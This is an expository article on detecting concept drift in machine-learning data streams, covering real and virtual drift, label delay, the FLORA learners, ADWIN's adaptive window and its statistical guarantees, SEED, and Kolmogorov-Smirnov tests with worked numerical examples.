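# Concept drift detection by watching the data or watching the model

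## Concept drift and what a drift detector does

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates a predictive model's data. It is a common reason why a model that did well in testing does badly a year later. For example, a bank might train a model to detect fraud in past payments and use it on new ones, but then the fraudsters switch methods. Or a chemical plant might replace a sensor with one that has a different calibration. The model keeps producing answers, usually with no sign that more of them are wrong.

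A drift detector runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when such a change seems to have happened. Many detectors borrow from industrial quality control, where engineers chart measurements of a product and stop the production line when the measurements stray too far from normal. Some detectors watch the incoming data and others watch the model. The choice matters because one kind can miss a change that the other detects easily.

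### Streams, concepts and kinds of drift

Concept drift occurs in a data stream, where examples arrive one after another with no fixed end. Each example has an input x, such as the details of a card payment, and a true label y, such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate", which may arrive later than the input. The concept at time t is the joint probability distribution p_t(x, y) from which the pair is drawn. Drift has occurred between times t and u if p_t(x, y) ≠ p_u(x, y). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) also gives each drift a start and an end. The number of examples between them is the drift's width, which is zero when the switch is instant.

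A concept here is a probability distribution, whereas the classical definition was a set of objects, or equivalently a function from inputs to labels. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, object that such a function cannot give different labels to two cases with identical inputs. Real applications contain many such cases, as when two borrowers give the same answers on a form and only one defaults.

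The joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Real drift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between inputs and labels. Virtual drift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x) stays the same. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a reader who is looking for a flat and wants news about dwelling houses but not holiday homes. If the news site changes its editor, the writing style changes but the reader's interests do not, so the drift is virtual. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the same articles get the opposite labels, so the drift is real.

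Their example also includes a crisis that brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, which changes the class frequencies p(y). All these changes can happen together. Webb and colleagues note that p(y) cannot change unless p(x) or p(y|x) does. In the news example, p(y) changed because p(x) did, but it can also change through real drift while p(x) stays the same. For example, if a factory makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate, and engineers halve the defect rate of one, the overall share of defects falls from 10% to 7.5%.

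A change in class frequencies can also set off a detector that watches a model's errors, even if the model's error rate on each class stays the same. Suppose a model misclassifies 2% of legitimate payments and 20% of fraudulent ones. If fraud rises from 10% to 20% of payments, the overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 5.6%. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, count an alarm in such a case as spurious. That seems a little strict, because the operator is getting more wrong answers and, when the classes overlap, Bayes' rule implies that a shift in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed alters p(y|x).

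The terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) lists "sampling shift", "temporary drift" and "feature change" as other names for virtual drift, and "concept shift" appears in its tables as a name for both real drift and sudden drift. Gama and colleagues use "virtual drift" for any change in p(x), whether or not p(y|x) also changes.

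### One model, two changes

A small example shows the difference between real and virtual drift. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true label is 1 for inputs above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model has learned exactly this rule, so its error is zero.

In change A, the true boundary moves to 0.6 and the input distribution p(x) stays the same. The model still predicts 1 for inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, where the true label is now 0. A tenth of all inputs fall there, so the error rises from 0 to 10%. This is real drift. Because p(x) has not changed, no test on the inputs can detect it, however large the sample.

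In change B the inputs become uniform on the interval from 0.5 to 1 and the rule stays the same. This is virtual drift, and it is obvious from the inputs, because under the old distribution the chance of twenty in a row above 0.5 was about one in a million. The error remains 0, so someone who looked only at the model's mistakes would miss the change, but missing it would do no harm.

The share of examples with label 1 falls from 50% to 40% in change A and rises from 50% to 100% in change B. Class frequencies shift in both cases, so a shift alone does not distinguish them.

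Change B is harmless only because the model was perfect. *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) states more generally that only real drift moves the true boundary, but either kind can affect whether the learned boundary is still good enough. If the model had put its boundary at 0.55, it would have been wrong on the 5% of inputs between 0.5 and 0.55. After change B, 10% of inputs fall in that range, so the error would double even though the rule hasn't changed.

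### How fast a concept changes

Drift also differs in its course over time. Abrupt drift is a switch at a single point, as when the plant replaces its sensor. In incremental drift the concept passes through many intermediate versions, as when the old sensor slowly wears out. Gradual drift, in the usual sense, involves two distinct concepts that coexist for a while, with a growing share of examples from the new one; the reader who drifts from houses to holidays may go back and forth between them for weeks. Webb and colleagues, who call this last pattern probabilistic drift and use "gradual" more broadly, write the mixture as

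(1 − f) p_old + f p_new

with f rising from 0 to 1.

Change A could happen in any of these ways, and the error rate would not always distinguish them. If the boundary slides from 0.5 towards 0.6, the model's error is 3% when the boundary reaches 0.53. If each example instead follows either the old rule or the new one, the error is also 3% when f reaches 0.3. But the mistakes fall in different places. With the sliding boundary, the model is always wrong between 0.5 and 0.53, while with the mixture it is wrong 30% of the time between 0.5 and 0.6.

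In recurring drift, a concept that held earlier returns, for example with the seasons. It may then make sense to reuse a stored model. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as finding the best-matching past concept in the shortest time.

A single odd example is an outlier, not drift. Bayram and colleagues report that some definitions therefore require a new concept to last for at least two time points. Short episodes are still hard to handle. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, when an online shop's sales follow a different pattern for one day. If the shop retrains its model that day, the model may be wrong on Tuesday.

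### Signal, test and alarm

Almost every detector has three parts: a monitored signal, which is a sequence of values computed from the stream; a test of whether the signal has changed by more than chance would explain; and an alarm, which leads to retraining or inspection.

The signal is necessary because nobody can observe p(y|x) directly. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) describe the predictive model as a measuring instrument, since a change in the relation between inputs and labels becomes measurable when the model's errors increase. The same drift can therefore look different through different models. In their trial on one artificial stream with gradual drift, the detector that scored best with one type of model scored worst with another.

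The test is necessary because two samples from the same distribution never match exactly. It starts from the hypothesis that nothing has changed, measures the difference between older and newer values, and rejects the hypothesis if that difference passes a threshold. Lu and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps: collecting chunks of data, optionally reducing them to key features, measuring the difference, and judging its significance. The first two steps produce the signal, and the last two make up the test.

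After an alarm, the system usually retrains the model. In the general scheme in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026), the system keeps a buffer of recent examples, retrains the model on it when the test passes its threshold, and then empties the buffer. But if a fault upstream corrupts the inputs, the error rate may climb just as it does under real drift, and automatic retraining then fits the model to corrupted data. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats retraining as one of several responses. The system can also alert a person and leave the model alone, or go back to an earlier version if a retrained model performs worse.

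Detectors fall provisionally into two families, depending on the signal they use. Data-based monitoring uses a signal computed from the data alone, usually from the inputs, such as a feature's mean or histogram. Model-based monitoring uses a signal that the model helps produce, such as its errors, outputs, parameters or explanations of its predictions. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, most published detectors track the model's performance. The best-known example is DDM, which follows the error rate.

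Of changes A and B, a test on the inputs misses the harmful one and fires on the harmless one, while a test on the errors does the opposite. Errors are therefore often the better signal for an operator who cares about accuracy. But measuring an error requires a true label, which may be late or missing, whereas inputs are available immediately. Some model-based signals also need no labels, because they use only the model's outputs, so the two families do not divide neatly into detectors that need labels and detectors that don't.

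The division between watching the data and watching the model is provisional because many of the methods can do either. ADWIN, for instance, compares averages within a window of recent numbers, which can be sensor readings or the model's errors. Surveys differ in how they classify such methods.

### Testing before training

An error-based signal requires a fair way to count errors while the model is still learning. The standard method is prequential evaluation, short for "predictive sequential", which Prati and de Faria trace to the statistician Dawid in 1984. For each new example, the model makes a prediction, the label arrives, the system records whether the prediction was right, and the model may then learn from the example. Because testing comes before training, every example provides a fair test and none has to be set aside. Ordinary cross-validation is unsuitable because it shuffles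 together examples from different times.

However, a plain running average of these results reacts slowly. If a model has an error rate of 5% over 10,000 examples and 15% over the next 500, the average over the whole stream is still only about 5.5%. Evaluators therefore use a sliding window of recent examples, or multiply the weight of older results by a fading factor slightly below 1 at every step. A factor of 0.99 gives a memory of roughly 100 examples.

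A model that learns after each test can recover from a drift before the detector has gathered enough evidence to report it. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) attached a separate error monitor to an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that keep learning and replace one another when errors rise. In 100 runs at each size of drift, the monitor, set to a cautious threshold, caught none of the drifts that raised the error rate by more than 24 percentage points, because accuracy recovered too quickly. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the alarm is for, but an operator who relied on it would not have learned that a drift had occurred.

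### Waiting for labels

The usual prequential scheme also assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction. The label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true label. It can be negligible in forecasting food sales. Gama and colleagues point out that in credit scoring, the true label for a prediction of bankruptcy within a year arrives a year later. Some labels never arrive, because a lender does not learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

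When labels are delayed, *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) keeps each example in a queue until its label arrives, then scores the prediction the model made when the example came in. The resulting error signal is correct but out of date. In an experiment in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), a label delay of 10,000 examples delayed detections by about as many examples.

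Sadeghian and colleagues handle this with two clocks. One covers everything that depends on labels and runs late by the length of the delay, while the other covers everything computed from the inputs alone and runs in the present. In change A with a delay of 1,000 examples, the model makes about 100 mistakes before the first one is discovered. A detector on the inputs wouldn't have to wait for labels, but there would be nothing for it to detect in change A.

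### False alarms and detection delay

Even when labels arrive immediately, a detector needs some evidence before it can respond. A false alarm is an alarm raised when no drift has occurred, and the detection delay is the number of examples between the start of a drift and the alarm that detects it. Reducing false alarms generally increases the delay, and vice versa.

Suppose a model's error rate is 5% before a drift and 15% after it, and a detector counts the errors among the last 100 examples. At any given moment before the drift, the chance of a false alarm is about 2.8% if the alarm threshold is 10 errors and about 0.15% if it is 13. After the drift, the expected count rises from 5 by one error for every ten new examples, so it reaches 10 after 50 examples and 13 after 80. Smaller drifts may go undetected. If the error rate rose to only 8%, the expected count would level off at 8, and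 a detector with the higher threshold could take a long time to raise an alarm.

No setting is right for every use, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Sadeghian and colleagues compared a system that retrained at every alarm with a more cautious one that also checked whether labels were available and whether performance had fallen. On streams with known drifts, the cautious system retrained before the true start of a drift only an eighth to a third as often. It still scored lower on most of those streams, where the score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was small, the policies that retrained most scored highest.

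## FLORA and ADWIN, which resize a window of recent examples

A detector that counts errors among the last 100 examples depends heavily on that window size. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% and we estimate it from the last n predictions. The estimate is typically off by 6 percentage points when n = 25 and by 0.6 when n = 2,500. But if the error rate then jumps to 30%, the estimate gets halfway to the new rate after about 13 examples with the short window and 1,250 with the long one.

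Learning from a window of recent examples involves the same trade-off. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, point out that a narrow window holds too few examples for a stable description of the concept, while a wide one slows the reaction to a change. The best length also depends on the kind of drift. Khan and Sadaoui warn that large windows may miss rapid drifts and small ones may miss gradual changes. If an error rate climbs steadily from 10% to 30% over 1,000 examples, it rises by only one percentage point every 50 examples, so a detector that looks at 50 examples at a time has almost no change to detect.

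Widmer and Kubat cite Helmbold and Long, who proved that a learner with a fixed window can keep its error below a chosen level if successive concepts differ very little. The window has to be longer when the permitted error is lower or the concept is more complex. Some limit on the changes is necessary, because no learner could do better than guess if the concept switched at random after every example between "everything is positive" and "everything is negative".

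Widmer and Kubat had a different kind of stream in mind, with stable periods between changes of any size. No single window length suits such a stream, because the window should be long while the concept is stable and short just after it changes. The program therefore has to detect when the concept has changed.

### FLORA's three sets of rules

FLORA, short for "floating rough approximation", is a family of programs that learn a concept from a window of recent labelled examples. Each example is an object with attributes such as size, colour and shape, labelled positive if it belongs to the concept and negative if it doesn't. FLORA describes the concept with rules, each a combination of attribute values such as "small and red", and sorts them into three sets. ADES holds rules that match only positive examples in the window, NDES holds rules that match only negative ones, and PDES holds rules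 that match some of each. FLORA uses only ADES to make predictions, and predicts "positive" if a rule in that set matches a new object.

FLORA counts the positive and negative examples that each rule matches in the current window, and these counts determine which set the rule belongs to. When a positive example enters the window, FLORA raises the positive count of every matching rule in ADES and PDES, and moves any matching rule in NDES to PDES. If no ADES rule matches, FLORA tries to loosen one just enough to cover the example without also covering a rule in PDES or NDES. If that fails, it adds the example's full description to ADES as a new rule. Negative examples work the same way, with ADES and NDES swapped.

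When an example leaves the window, FLORA lowers the counts of the rules that matched it and deletes any rule in ADES or NDES whose count reaches zero. A PDES rule that loses its last positive example moves to NDES, and one that loses its last negative example moves to ADES.

Suppose the rule "small and red" is in ADES after matching twelve positive examples, and the concept then changes so that small red objects are negative. The first such object moves the rule to PDES, with counts of twelve and one, and FLORA stops using it for predictions. As the twelve older examples leave the window, the positive count falls to zero and the rule moves to NDES. If the negative example had been noise, the rule would have returned to ADES once that example left the window, which is why FLORA keeps contradicted rules in PDES instead of deleting them.

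FLORA has no operation that makes a rule more specific. An overly general rule disappears only when the examples that supported it leave the window, so the length of the window determines how long such a mistake can last.

### How FLORA2 sets the length

The first version of FLORA had a fixed window. FLORA2 adjusts the window after every example, using two signals from the model. One is its accuracy over a fixed number of recent predictions. The other is the coverage N/S, where N is the number of positive examples that the ADES rules cover and S is the total number of conditions in those rules ("small and red" has two). Coverage is high when a few short rules cover many examples. After a change, long, specific rules replace general ones in ADES, so N falls and S rises.

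The heuristic has three thresholds: lc = 1.2 for low coverage, hc = 4.0 for high coverage, and p = 70% for acceptable accuracy. FLORA2 adds the new example, then applies the first case that fits.

| Condition | Interpretation | Old examples deleted | Change in window length |
|---|---|---|---|
| N/S below 1.2, or accuracy below 70% and falling | Drift suspected | 20% of the window | Shrinks by about a fifth |
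| N/S above 8.0 (twice hc) and accuracy above 70% | Extremely stable | 2 | Shrinks by 1 |
| N/S above 4.0 and accuracy above 70% | Stable enough | 1 | None |
| Anything else | More examples needed | 0 | Grows by 1 |

The second case is meant to save memory when nothing is wrong and a simple description already covers plenty of examples.

If ADES contains only "small and red", which covers twelve positive examples, the coverage is 12/2 = 6. With an accuracy of 90%, the window keeps its length. If the concept then changes and ADES soon contains three full descriptions, each with three conditions and covering one example, coverage falls to 3/9, or about 0.33, and FLORA2 deletes a fifth of the window. Five such cuts in a row shrink a window of 50 examples to about 20.

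The thresholds have no statistical basis, and Widmer and Kubat concede that the heuristic is very sensitive to the language in which the rules are written. If the labels are so noisy that no model can exceed 65% accuracy, accuracy is also always below the threshold p, so any dip counts as suspected drift and the two stable cases never apply.

### Tests on artificial concepts

Widmer and Kubat first tested FLORA2 on a problem that Schlimmer and Granger had devised in 1986 for STAGGER, an earlier program for learning changing concepts. Objects were positive at first if they were small and red, then if they were green or circular, and finally if they were medium-sized or large. The concept changed after every 40 training examples. After each example, the researchers measured accuracy on 100 separate test objects, and they averaged the results over 10 runs.

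Accuracy dropped sharply at each change and soon climbed back towards 100%. In a typical run, the window grew briefly after a change before shrinking, presumably because coverage and accuracy passed through the "anything else" range as they fell. FLORA2 seemed to recover about as quickly as STAGGER, but the comparison relied on STAGGER's published curves, and the test had no noise.

A second experiment varied the size of the change. The objects had six yes-or-no attributes, a1 to a6. Concept A was "a1 or a2 or a3" and concept B was "a4 or a5 or a6", while two intermediate concepts shared some attributes with each. FLORA2 recovered faster when successive concepts were more alike, and it took longest to recover after a direct switch from A to B.

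The slow-drift experiment used the mixture form of gradual drift. The old concept was "a1 and a2", and the new one was "a3 and a4, or a5 and a6". From example 500, the share of examples that followed the old concept fell steadily from 100% to zero, over 0 (a sudden switch), 50, 100 or 200 examples. A fixed test set makes little sense while two concepts coexist, so the researchers measured accuracy over the last 20 predictions on incoming examples. Slower drifts produced a longer dip in accuracy, but FLORA2 usually regained high accuracy shortly after the transition ended. In all four conditions the window narrowed when the drift began and grew again afterwards, and it narrowed most steeply after the sudden switch. FLORA2 detected abrupt changes more easily, whereas the theory of Helmbold and Long assumes steady and almost imperceptible drift.

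### FLORA3 and FLORA4

FLORA3 adds a memory for recurring drift. It stores its current rules when the window heuristic indicates stability. When the heuristic signals possible drift, FLORA3 finds the stored set of rules that best fits the examples in the window and reprocesses those examples starting from those rules. It adopts the result if its ADES is more concise than the current one. Widmer and Kubat cycled through the three STAGGER concepts three times. From the first repetition onwards, FLORA3 recovered faster than FLORA2 in almost all phases. However, FLORA3 did worse when the third concept first appeared, because it sometimes brought back an old concept by mistake. It usually stored between four and seven concepts, although there were only three.

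FLORA4 deals with wrong labels. In the earlier versions, a single negative example pushes a rule out of ADES, even if the rule has matched dozens of positive ones. FLORA4 computes an 80% confidence interval for each rule's accuracy and another for the share of positive examples in the stream. It keeps a rule in ADES while the rule's interval lies wholly above the other one, moves it to PDES if they overlap, and deletes it if its interval lies wholly below. In a test on the STAGGER concepts, the researchers gave a random label to 20% of the training examples, which makes about 10% of the labels wrong. FLORA4 reacted to each change a little later than FLORA3, because it needed several contradictions before it dropped a rule, but then it overtook FLORA3 by a wide margin. FLORA3's window grew and shrank even while the concept was stable.

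### ADWIN's search for a cut

FLORA4's intervals judge individual rules, and the length of the window still depends on the thresholds lc, hc and p. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, put a statistical test in charge of the window itself. Their aim was to spare the user from having to guess a time scale for change, and to give bounds on both false alarms and missed changes. ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", stores a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 and contains no learner of its own. For each new number it takes these steps:

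1. Add the number to the window.
2. For every way of splitting the window into an older part W₀ and a newer part W₁, compare the averages of the two parts.
3. If the averages at some split differ by at least a threshold ε_cut, report a change, discard the older part, and search what remains in the same way.
4. If no split passes the threshold, keep the whole window.

ADWIN tries every way of splitting its window into a reference window and a current window, so the user doesn't have to choose their lengths. While nothing changes, the whole window grows and its average becomes more precise.

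Chen (2016), in *Characterizing Drifts for Proactive Drift Detection in Data Streams*, gives the threshold as

ε_cut = √( (1/(2m)) · ln(4/δ′) ), where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and δ′ = δ/n

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the older and newer parts, and n = n₀ + n₁ is the length of the window. The user chooses δ, a number between 0 and 1 that limits the probability of a false alarm. m acts as an effective sample size and is always smaller than both n₀ and n₁.

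The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded, independent numbers is likely to be from its expected value. If the data has not changed, the probability that the averages on either side of a single split differ by ε_cut or more is below δ′. A window of n values has n − 1 splits, each of which could cause a false alarm, so ADWIN sets δ′ to δ/n to keep the total probability of a false alarm below δ.

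### A jump from 0.10 to 0.30

For a window of 1,000 values split into two halves of 500, with δ = 0.002, m = 250 and δ′ = 0.000002. The logarithm of 4/δ′ is about 14.5, and dividing it by 2m = 500 gives 0.029. The threshold is the square root of this, 0.17. If the average rises from 0.10 in the older half to 0.30 in the newer half, the gap of 0.20 exceeds the threshold and ADWIN cuts the window.

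The value m is half the harmonic mean of the two lengths, though some papers, including *Proactive Drift Detection* by Chen, Koh and Riddle, call it the harmonic mean. A programmer who used the harmonic mean, 500, would get a threshold of 0.12 and lose the guarantee.

The threshold is much higher for lopsided splits. If the newer part contains only 10 of the 1,000 values, ε_cut is 0.86, so ten surprising values can hardly ever trigger a cut. But ADWIN doesn't need 500 new values either. With 500 old values averaging 0.10, the expected gap of 0.20 reaches the threshold after about 280 new ones. With 10,000 old values, it takes about 215, because the older average is more precise. If the average rises only to 0.20, still with 10,000 old values, ADWIN needs about 920 new ones instead of 215. This roughly matches the rule cited by Minato and colleagues that the number of examples needed grows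 with the inverse square of the jump.

The window may still contain some old values after a cut, because the split that passes the threshold may lie somewhat before the true change.

### False alarms and missed changes

Bifet and Gavaldà give two guarantees. If the expected value has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN shrinks the window at that step with probability at most δ. If the window can be split into two parts whose expected values differ by more than 2ε_cut, ADWIN shrinks it to the newer part or something shorter with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor of 2 allows for sampling error, which can make the observed gap smaller than the true one by as much as ε_cut.

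ADWIN's δ bounds the false positive rate, but it bounds the false negative rate only for changes larger than 2ε_cut. The usual summary, as in the review by Lu and colleagues, omits this condition. In the worked case 2ε_cut is 0.34, so the false negative guarantee doesn't apply to a true jump of 0.20. ADWIN would still probably catch it, because with error indicators as the signal, the observed gap at the middle split exceeds ε_cut (0.17) about 89% of the time. A guarantee for a jump of this size would require about 1,565 values on each side of the split.

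The first guarantee is also weaker than it may appear, because it applies to each step separately. Chen points out that with 1,000 examples a day, a false alarm rate of 1% means about ten false alarms a day. A δ of 0.002 would still allow two, although Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound and the actual rate on independent data should be far lower.

Making δ smaller has little effect on the threshold, because δ appears inside a logarithm. In the worked case, ε_cut is 0.150 for δ = 0.05 and 0.174 for δ = 0.001. The choice of δ can still matter. *When to Retrain* (2026) calibrated ADWIN on the errors of a model that was wrong about 24% of the time before the drift. ADWIN raised no false alarms before the drift with δ = 0.002, but it occasionally missed an abrupt drift entirely with δ = 0.001. By the formula above, the lowest possible threshold in the paper's 500-value window is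 0.235 for δ = 0.002 and 0.241 for δ = 0.001, so the missed drifts must have been close to the limit of what ADWIN could detect.

The original proof also has a gap. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* that it treats the window length as fixed in advance, although ADWIN sets the length from the data. A window lasts a long time only if all the earlier tests found no change, so the inequality for a fixed set of values doesn't strictly apply to it.

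Their repair is to bound the error in every possible window of a stream of length T at once. There are at most T² such windows, so the bound for each has to be very strict. They set δ to 1/T³, with no further division by n, and use the threshold

ε_cut = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n₀) ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n₁) )

For a stream of 10,000 values and two halves of 500, this gives 0.33, about twice the earlier figure, so the jump from 0.10 to 0.30 would not trigger a cut at that point. Full rigour therefore makes ADWIN considerably less sensitive, and someone who runs it with δ = 0.002 is relying on the original argument and on the inequality being conservative.

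Komiyama and colleagues also prove bounds on the distance between the window's average and the true mean, summed over all T steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this total grows no faster than √T if nothing changes and √(MT) if there are M abrupt changes. For gradual drift in which the mean moves by at most T^(−d) per step, with d between 0 and 3/2, the bound is T^(1 − d/3). In all three cases, the average error per step shrinks as the stream gets longer.

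The bound for abrupt changes doesn't depend on their size, because ADWIN soon drops the old data after a large change, and a change too small to detect barely distorts the average. This is more useful to someone estimating the current mean than to an operator who wants an alarm, since small changes may still go unreported.

### A threshold that uses the variance

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the numbers, so it treats every signal as if it varied as much as possible. Many signals vary much less, such as the errors of a model that is nearly always right. For practical use Bifet and Gavaldà therefore suggest a second threshold:

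ε_cut = √( (2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′)

where σ² is the observed variance of the values in the window. Chen describes this bound as less rigorous. In the worked case it makes no difference, since both formulas give 0.17.

The gain is large when errors are rare. Change A, for instance, raised a perfect model's error rate from 0 to 10%. If the model had made no mistakes in the previous 10,000 examples, the first formula would require about 920 new examples before the expected gap of 0.10 reached the threshold. The second would require about 130, because a window of almost all zeros has a tiny variance.

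### Compressed storage

Checking every split of a million-value window each time a new value arrives would be too slow. An improved version, ADWIN2, groups the values into buckets and stores only a summary of each bucket, such as the number of values and their sum. Each of the newest values has its own bucket. When there are too many buckets of one size, ADWIN2 merges the two oldest into one twice as large, so older buckets hold 2, 4, 8 or more values. With at most five buckets of each size, fewer than 100 buckets are enough for a million values.

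ADWIN2 tests only the splits between buckets, and their number grows with the logarithm of the window's length. These splits are close together among recent examples, where a new change would be, and far apart among older ones. An old change that ADWIN2 has not yet found may therefore end up inside a large bucket, and ADWIN2 can then locate it only roughly.

Some software saves further time by testing less often. Minato and colleagues found that the River library runs ADWIN's test only once every 32 examples by default, which can delay an alarm by up to 31 examples. This delay matters little for a model that never adapts, but Minato and colleagues also attached an external ADWIN to an adaptive random forest whose internal ADWIN detectors ran at every example. With the default setting, the external ADWIN missed more than half of the drifts that raised the error rate by over 35 percentage points,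 because the forest often recovered between tests. When it also tested at every example, it missed fewer than 5% of the drifts that raised the error rate by over 30 points.

### Features or errors

ADWIN can monitor any sequence of numbers with a known range, whatever they measure, once they are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Bifet and Gavaldà used it on a model's mistakes, coded as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. For a temperature sensor that reads from 0 to 200 degrees, dividing each reading by 200 gives the right scale. A rise in the average from 20 to 60 degrees is then a rise from 0.10 to 0.30. This difference of 0.20 exceeds the first threshold, which is again 0.17 for two halves of 500 readings.

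Like any other test, ADWIN can detect change A from the errors but not from the inputs, and the reverse is true for change B. In change B the average input moves from 0.50 to 0.75, and an ADWIN with 10,000 earlier inputs in its window needs about 140 new ones to raise an alarm.

ADWIN compares only averages, so it misses a change that doesn't affect the average. If the temperature used to stay close to 100 degrees and now swings between 50 and 150, the readings still average 100. To catch this, the operator could feed ADWIN the squared distance from 100, but would have to anticipate the problem. The first threshold also makes small shifts harder to detect when a sensor's possible range is much wider than its usual one. If a sensor normally reads between 90 and 110 degrees but could read anything from 0 to 200, a shift of 10 degrees is only 0.05 on ADWIN's scale, and the threshold doesn't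 depend on how steady the readings usually are.

### Dependence between examples

Both guarantees assume that the numbers are independent. Chen lists this as one of ADWIN's three assumptions. The other two are that the values have a known range and that each comes from some distribution, which may differ from one moment to the next. Real streams often violate independence. A temperature reading is usually close to the one before, and a model's mistakes tend to cluster when similar cases arrive together.

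Suppose a model's error rate is a steady 10%, but its predictions are right or wrong in runs of ten. Two halves of 500 predictions then contain only 50 independent outcomes each, and their averages differ by more than 0.17 by chance about 0.5% of the time. The middle split alone therefore exceeds the 0.2% that δ = 0.002 allows for all the splits together. If the errors were independent, a gap that large would be nine standard deviations from zero and would practically never occur. An operator could average the errors over blocks longer than the runs and feed those averages to ADWIN, but ADWIN would then respond more slowly.

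Dependence can also make false alarms look useful. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) found that on real streams, detectors that raised more alarms usually led to higher classification accuracy. This was probably because examples with the same label tended to arrive together. After each alarm, the model relearned from a short stretch of examples that nearly all had the same label, and the next few examples usually had that label too. The higher accuracy therefore didn't show that the concept had changed at those points.

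*The Window Dilemma* (2026) raises a more basic objection that applies even to independent data. An alarm shows at best that the chosen examples appear to differ when divided in a particular way. Suppose a shop's sales average 0.1 on weekdays and 0.3 at weekends, on a scale from 0 to 1. A split on Friday night shows a large gap, but comparing one whole week with the next shows none. ADWIN tries every split and, given enough sales per day, will report a change at each weekend. No threshold can settle whether that change is drift, because the answer depends on whether the shop regards the weekly cycle as one concept or as two that alternate.

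### SEED

SEED is similar to ADWIN but tests fewer splits. Huang, Koh and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Detecting Volatility Shift in Data Streams*, a paper mainly about a stream's volatility, meaning how often it changes. SEED groups incoming numbers into blocks of equal size and tests for change only at the boundaries between blocks. At each boundary, it compares the averages on the two sides and drops the older side if they differ by more than ADWIN's variance-based threshold.

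Chen and colleagues illustrate the blocks with a short sequence of errors and correct predictions:

0001 | 1000 | 1001 | 1011 | 0111

These 20 values can be split in 19 places, but only four of those are block boundaries. SEED reduces the number of boundaries further by merging neighbouring blocks with similar averages. The first two blocks both average 0.25 and the last two both average 0.75, so SEED could merge each pair and leave two boundaries to test.

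SEED merges two blocks if their averages are within a tolerance that grows linearly with the blocks' relative arrival time in the stream. In CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, the default block size is 32, δ is 0.05 and the base tolerance is 0.01. The average of 32 error indicators can change only in steps of 1/32, or about 0.03, so at the base tolerance SEED merges two blocks only if they contain the same number of errors. A larger tolerance saves more work, but it could hide a slow drift, in which each block differs only slightly from the one before.

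Chen and colleagues built a variant, ProSeed, that chooses the merges differently. It estimates the typical interval between drifts from past alarms and predicts when the next one is due. It leaves the blocks around that time separate and merges those in between. This makes sense only if drifts follow a pattern, because a drift that comes at an unexpected time may fall inside a merged block, where ProSeed has no boundary to test.

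## Statistical tests that compare old and new inputs

ADWIN and SEED compare averages, but a two-sample test can compare whole distributions, so it can also detect a change in the spread or shape of a feature. Most data-based monitors use such a test to compare a reference window of older examples, often the training data, with a current window of recent ones. Many first reduce both windows to a form that can be compared, such as a histogram or a few summary features.

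The choice of windows affects which drifts the monitor can detect. *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (Heyden, Fouché and colleagues, 2023) notes that some detectors keep the reference window fixed while others slide two adjacent windows along the stream. Suppose the average of a feature rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day. Two adjacent one-day windows differ by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is too little to notice, but after 100 days the average is one standard deviation above that of a reference window fixed at the start. However, a fixed window keeps triggering alarms after a harmless permanent change until someone replaces the window.

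Some tests have a formula for the threshold. For others, a program can find it with a permutation test, which pools the two windows, splits the pool at random many times, and measures the difference each time. The results show how large the difference tends to be when nothing has changed, and the threshold is usually the value that only 5% of them exceed. *Frouros* (Céspedes Sisniega and López García, 2022) describes a software library that offers statistical tests and distance-based detectors. The tests return a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. The detectors return only a distance, so the user needs a permutation test to judge whether it is large.

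### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on one feature

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number. For any value z, let F_ref(z) be the share of reference examples at or below z, and F_cur(z) the same share for the current window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_cur(z)|

For example, if 40% of card payments used to be 20 euros or less and 50% are now, the gap at 20 euros is 0.10. If no other amount has a larger gap, D = 0.10.

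With n reference examples and m current ones, the critical distance at significance level α is approximately

D_crit = √( −½ ln(α/2) ) · √( (n + m)/(nm) )

At the 5% level, the first factor is 1.36. With 500 examples in each window, the critical distance is about 0.086, so a D of 0.10 (p-value about 0.013) triggers an alarm. The formula is the same for any continuous feature, so the operator doesn't need to know the feature's distribution.

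The test can detect the change that ADWIN missed, in which a temperature that used to stay close to 100 degrees began to swing between 50 and 150. About half the new readings lie well below almost all the old ones, so D is about 0.5. D is also about 0.5 in change B, where the inputs move to the upper half of their range.

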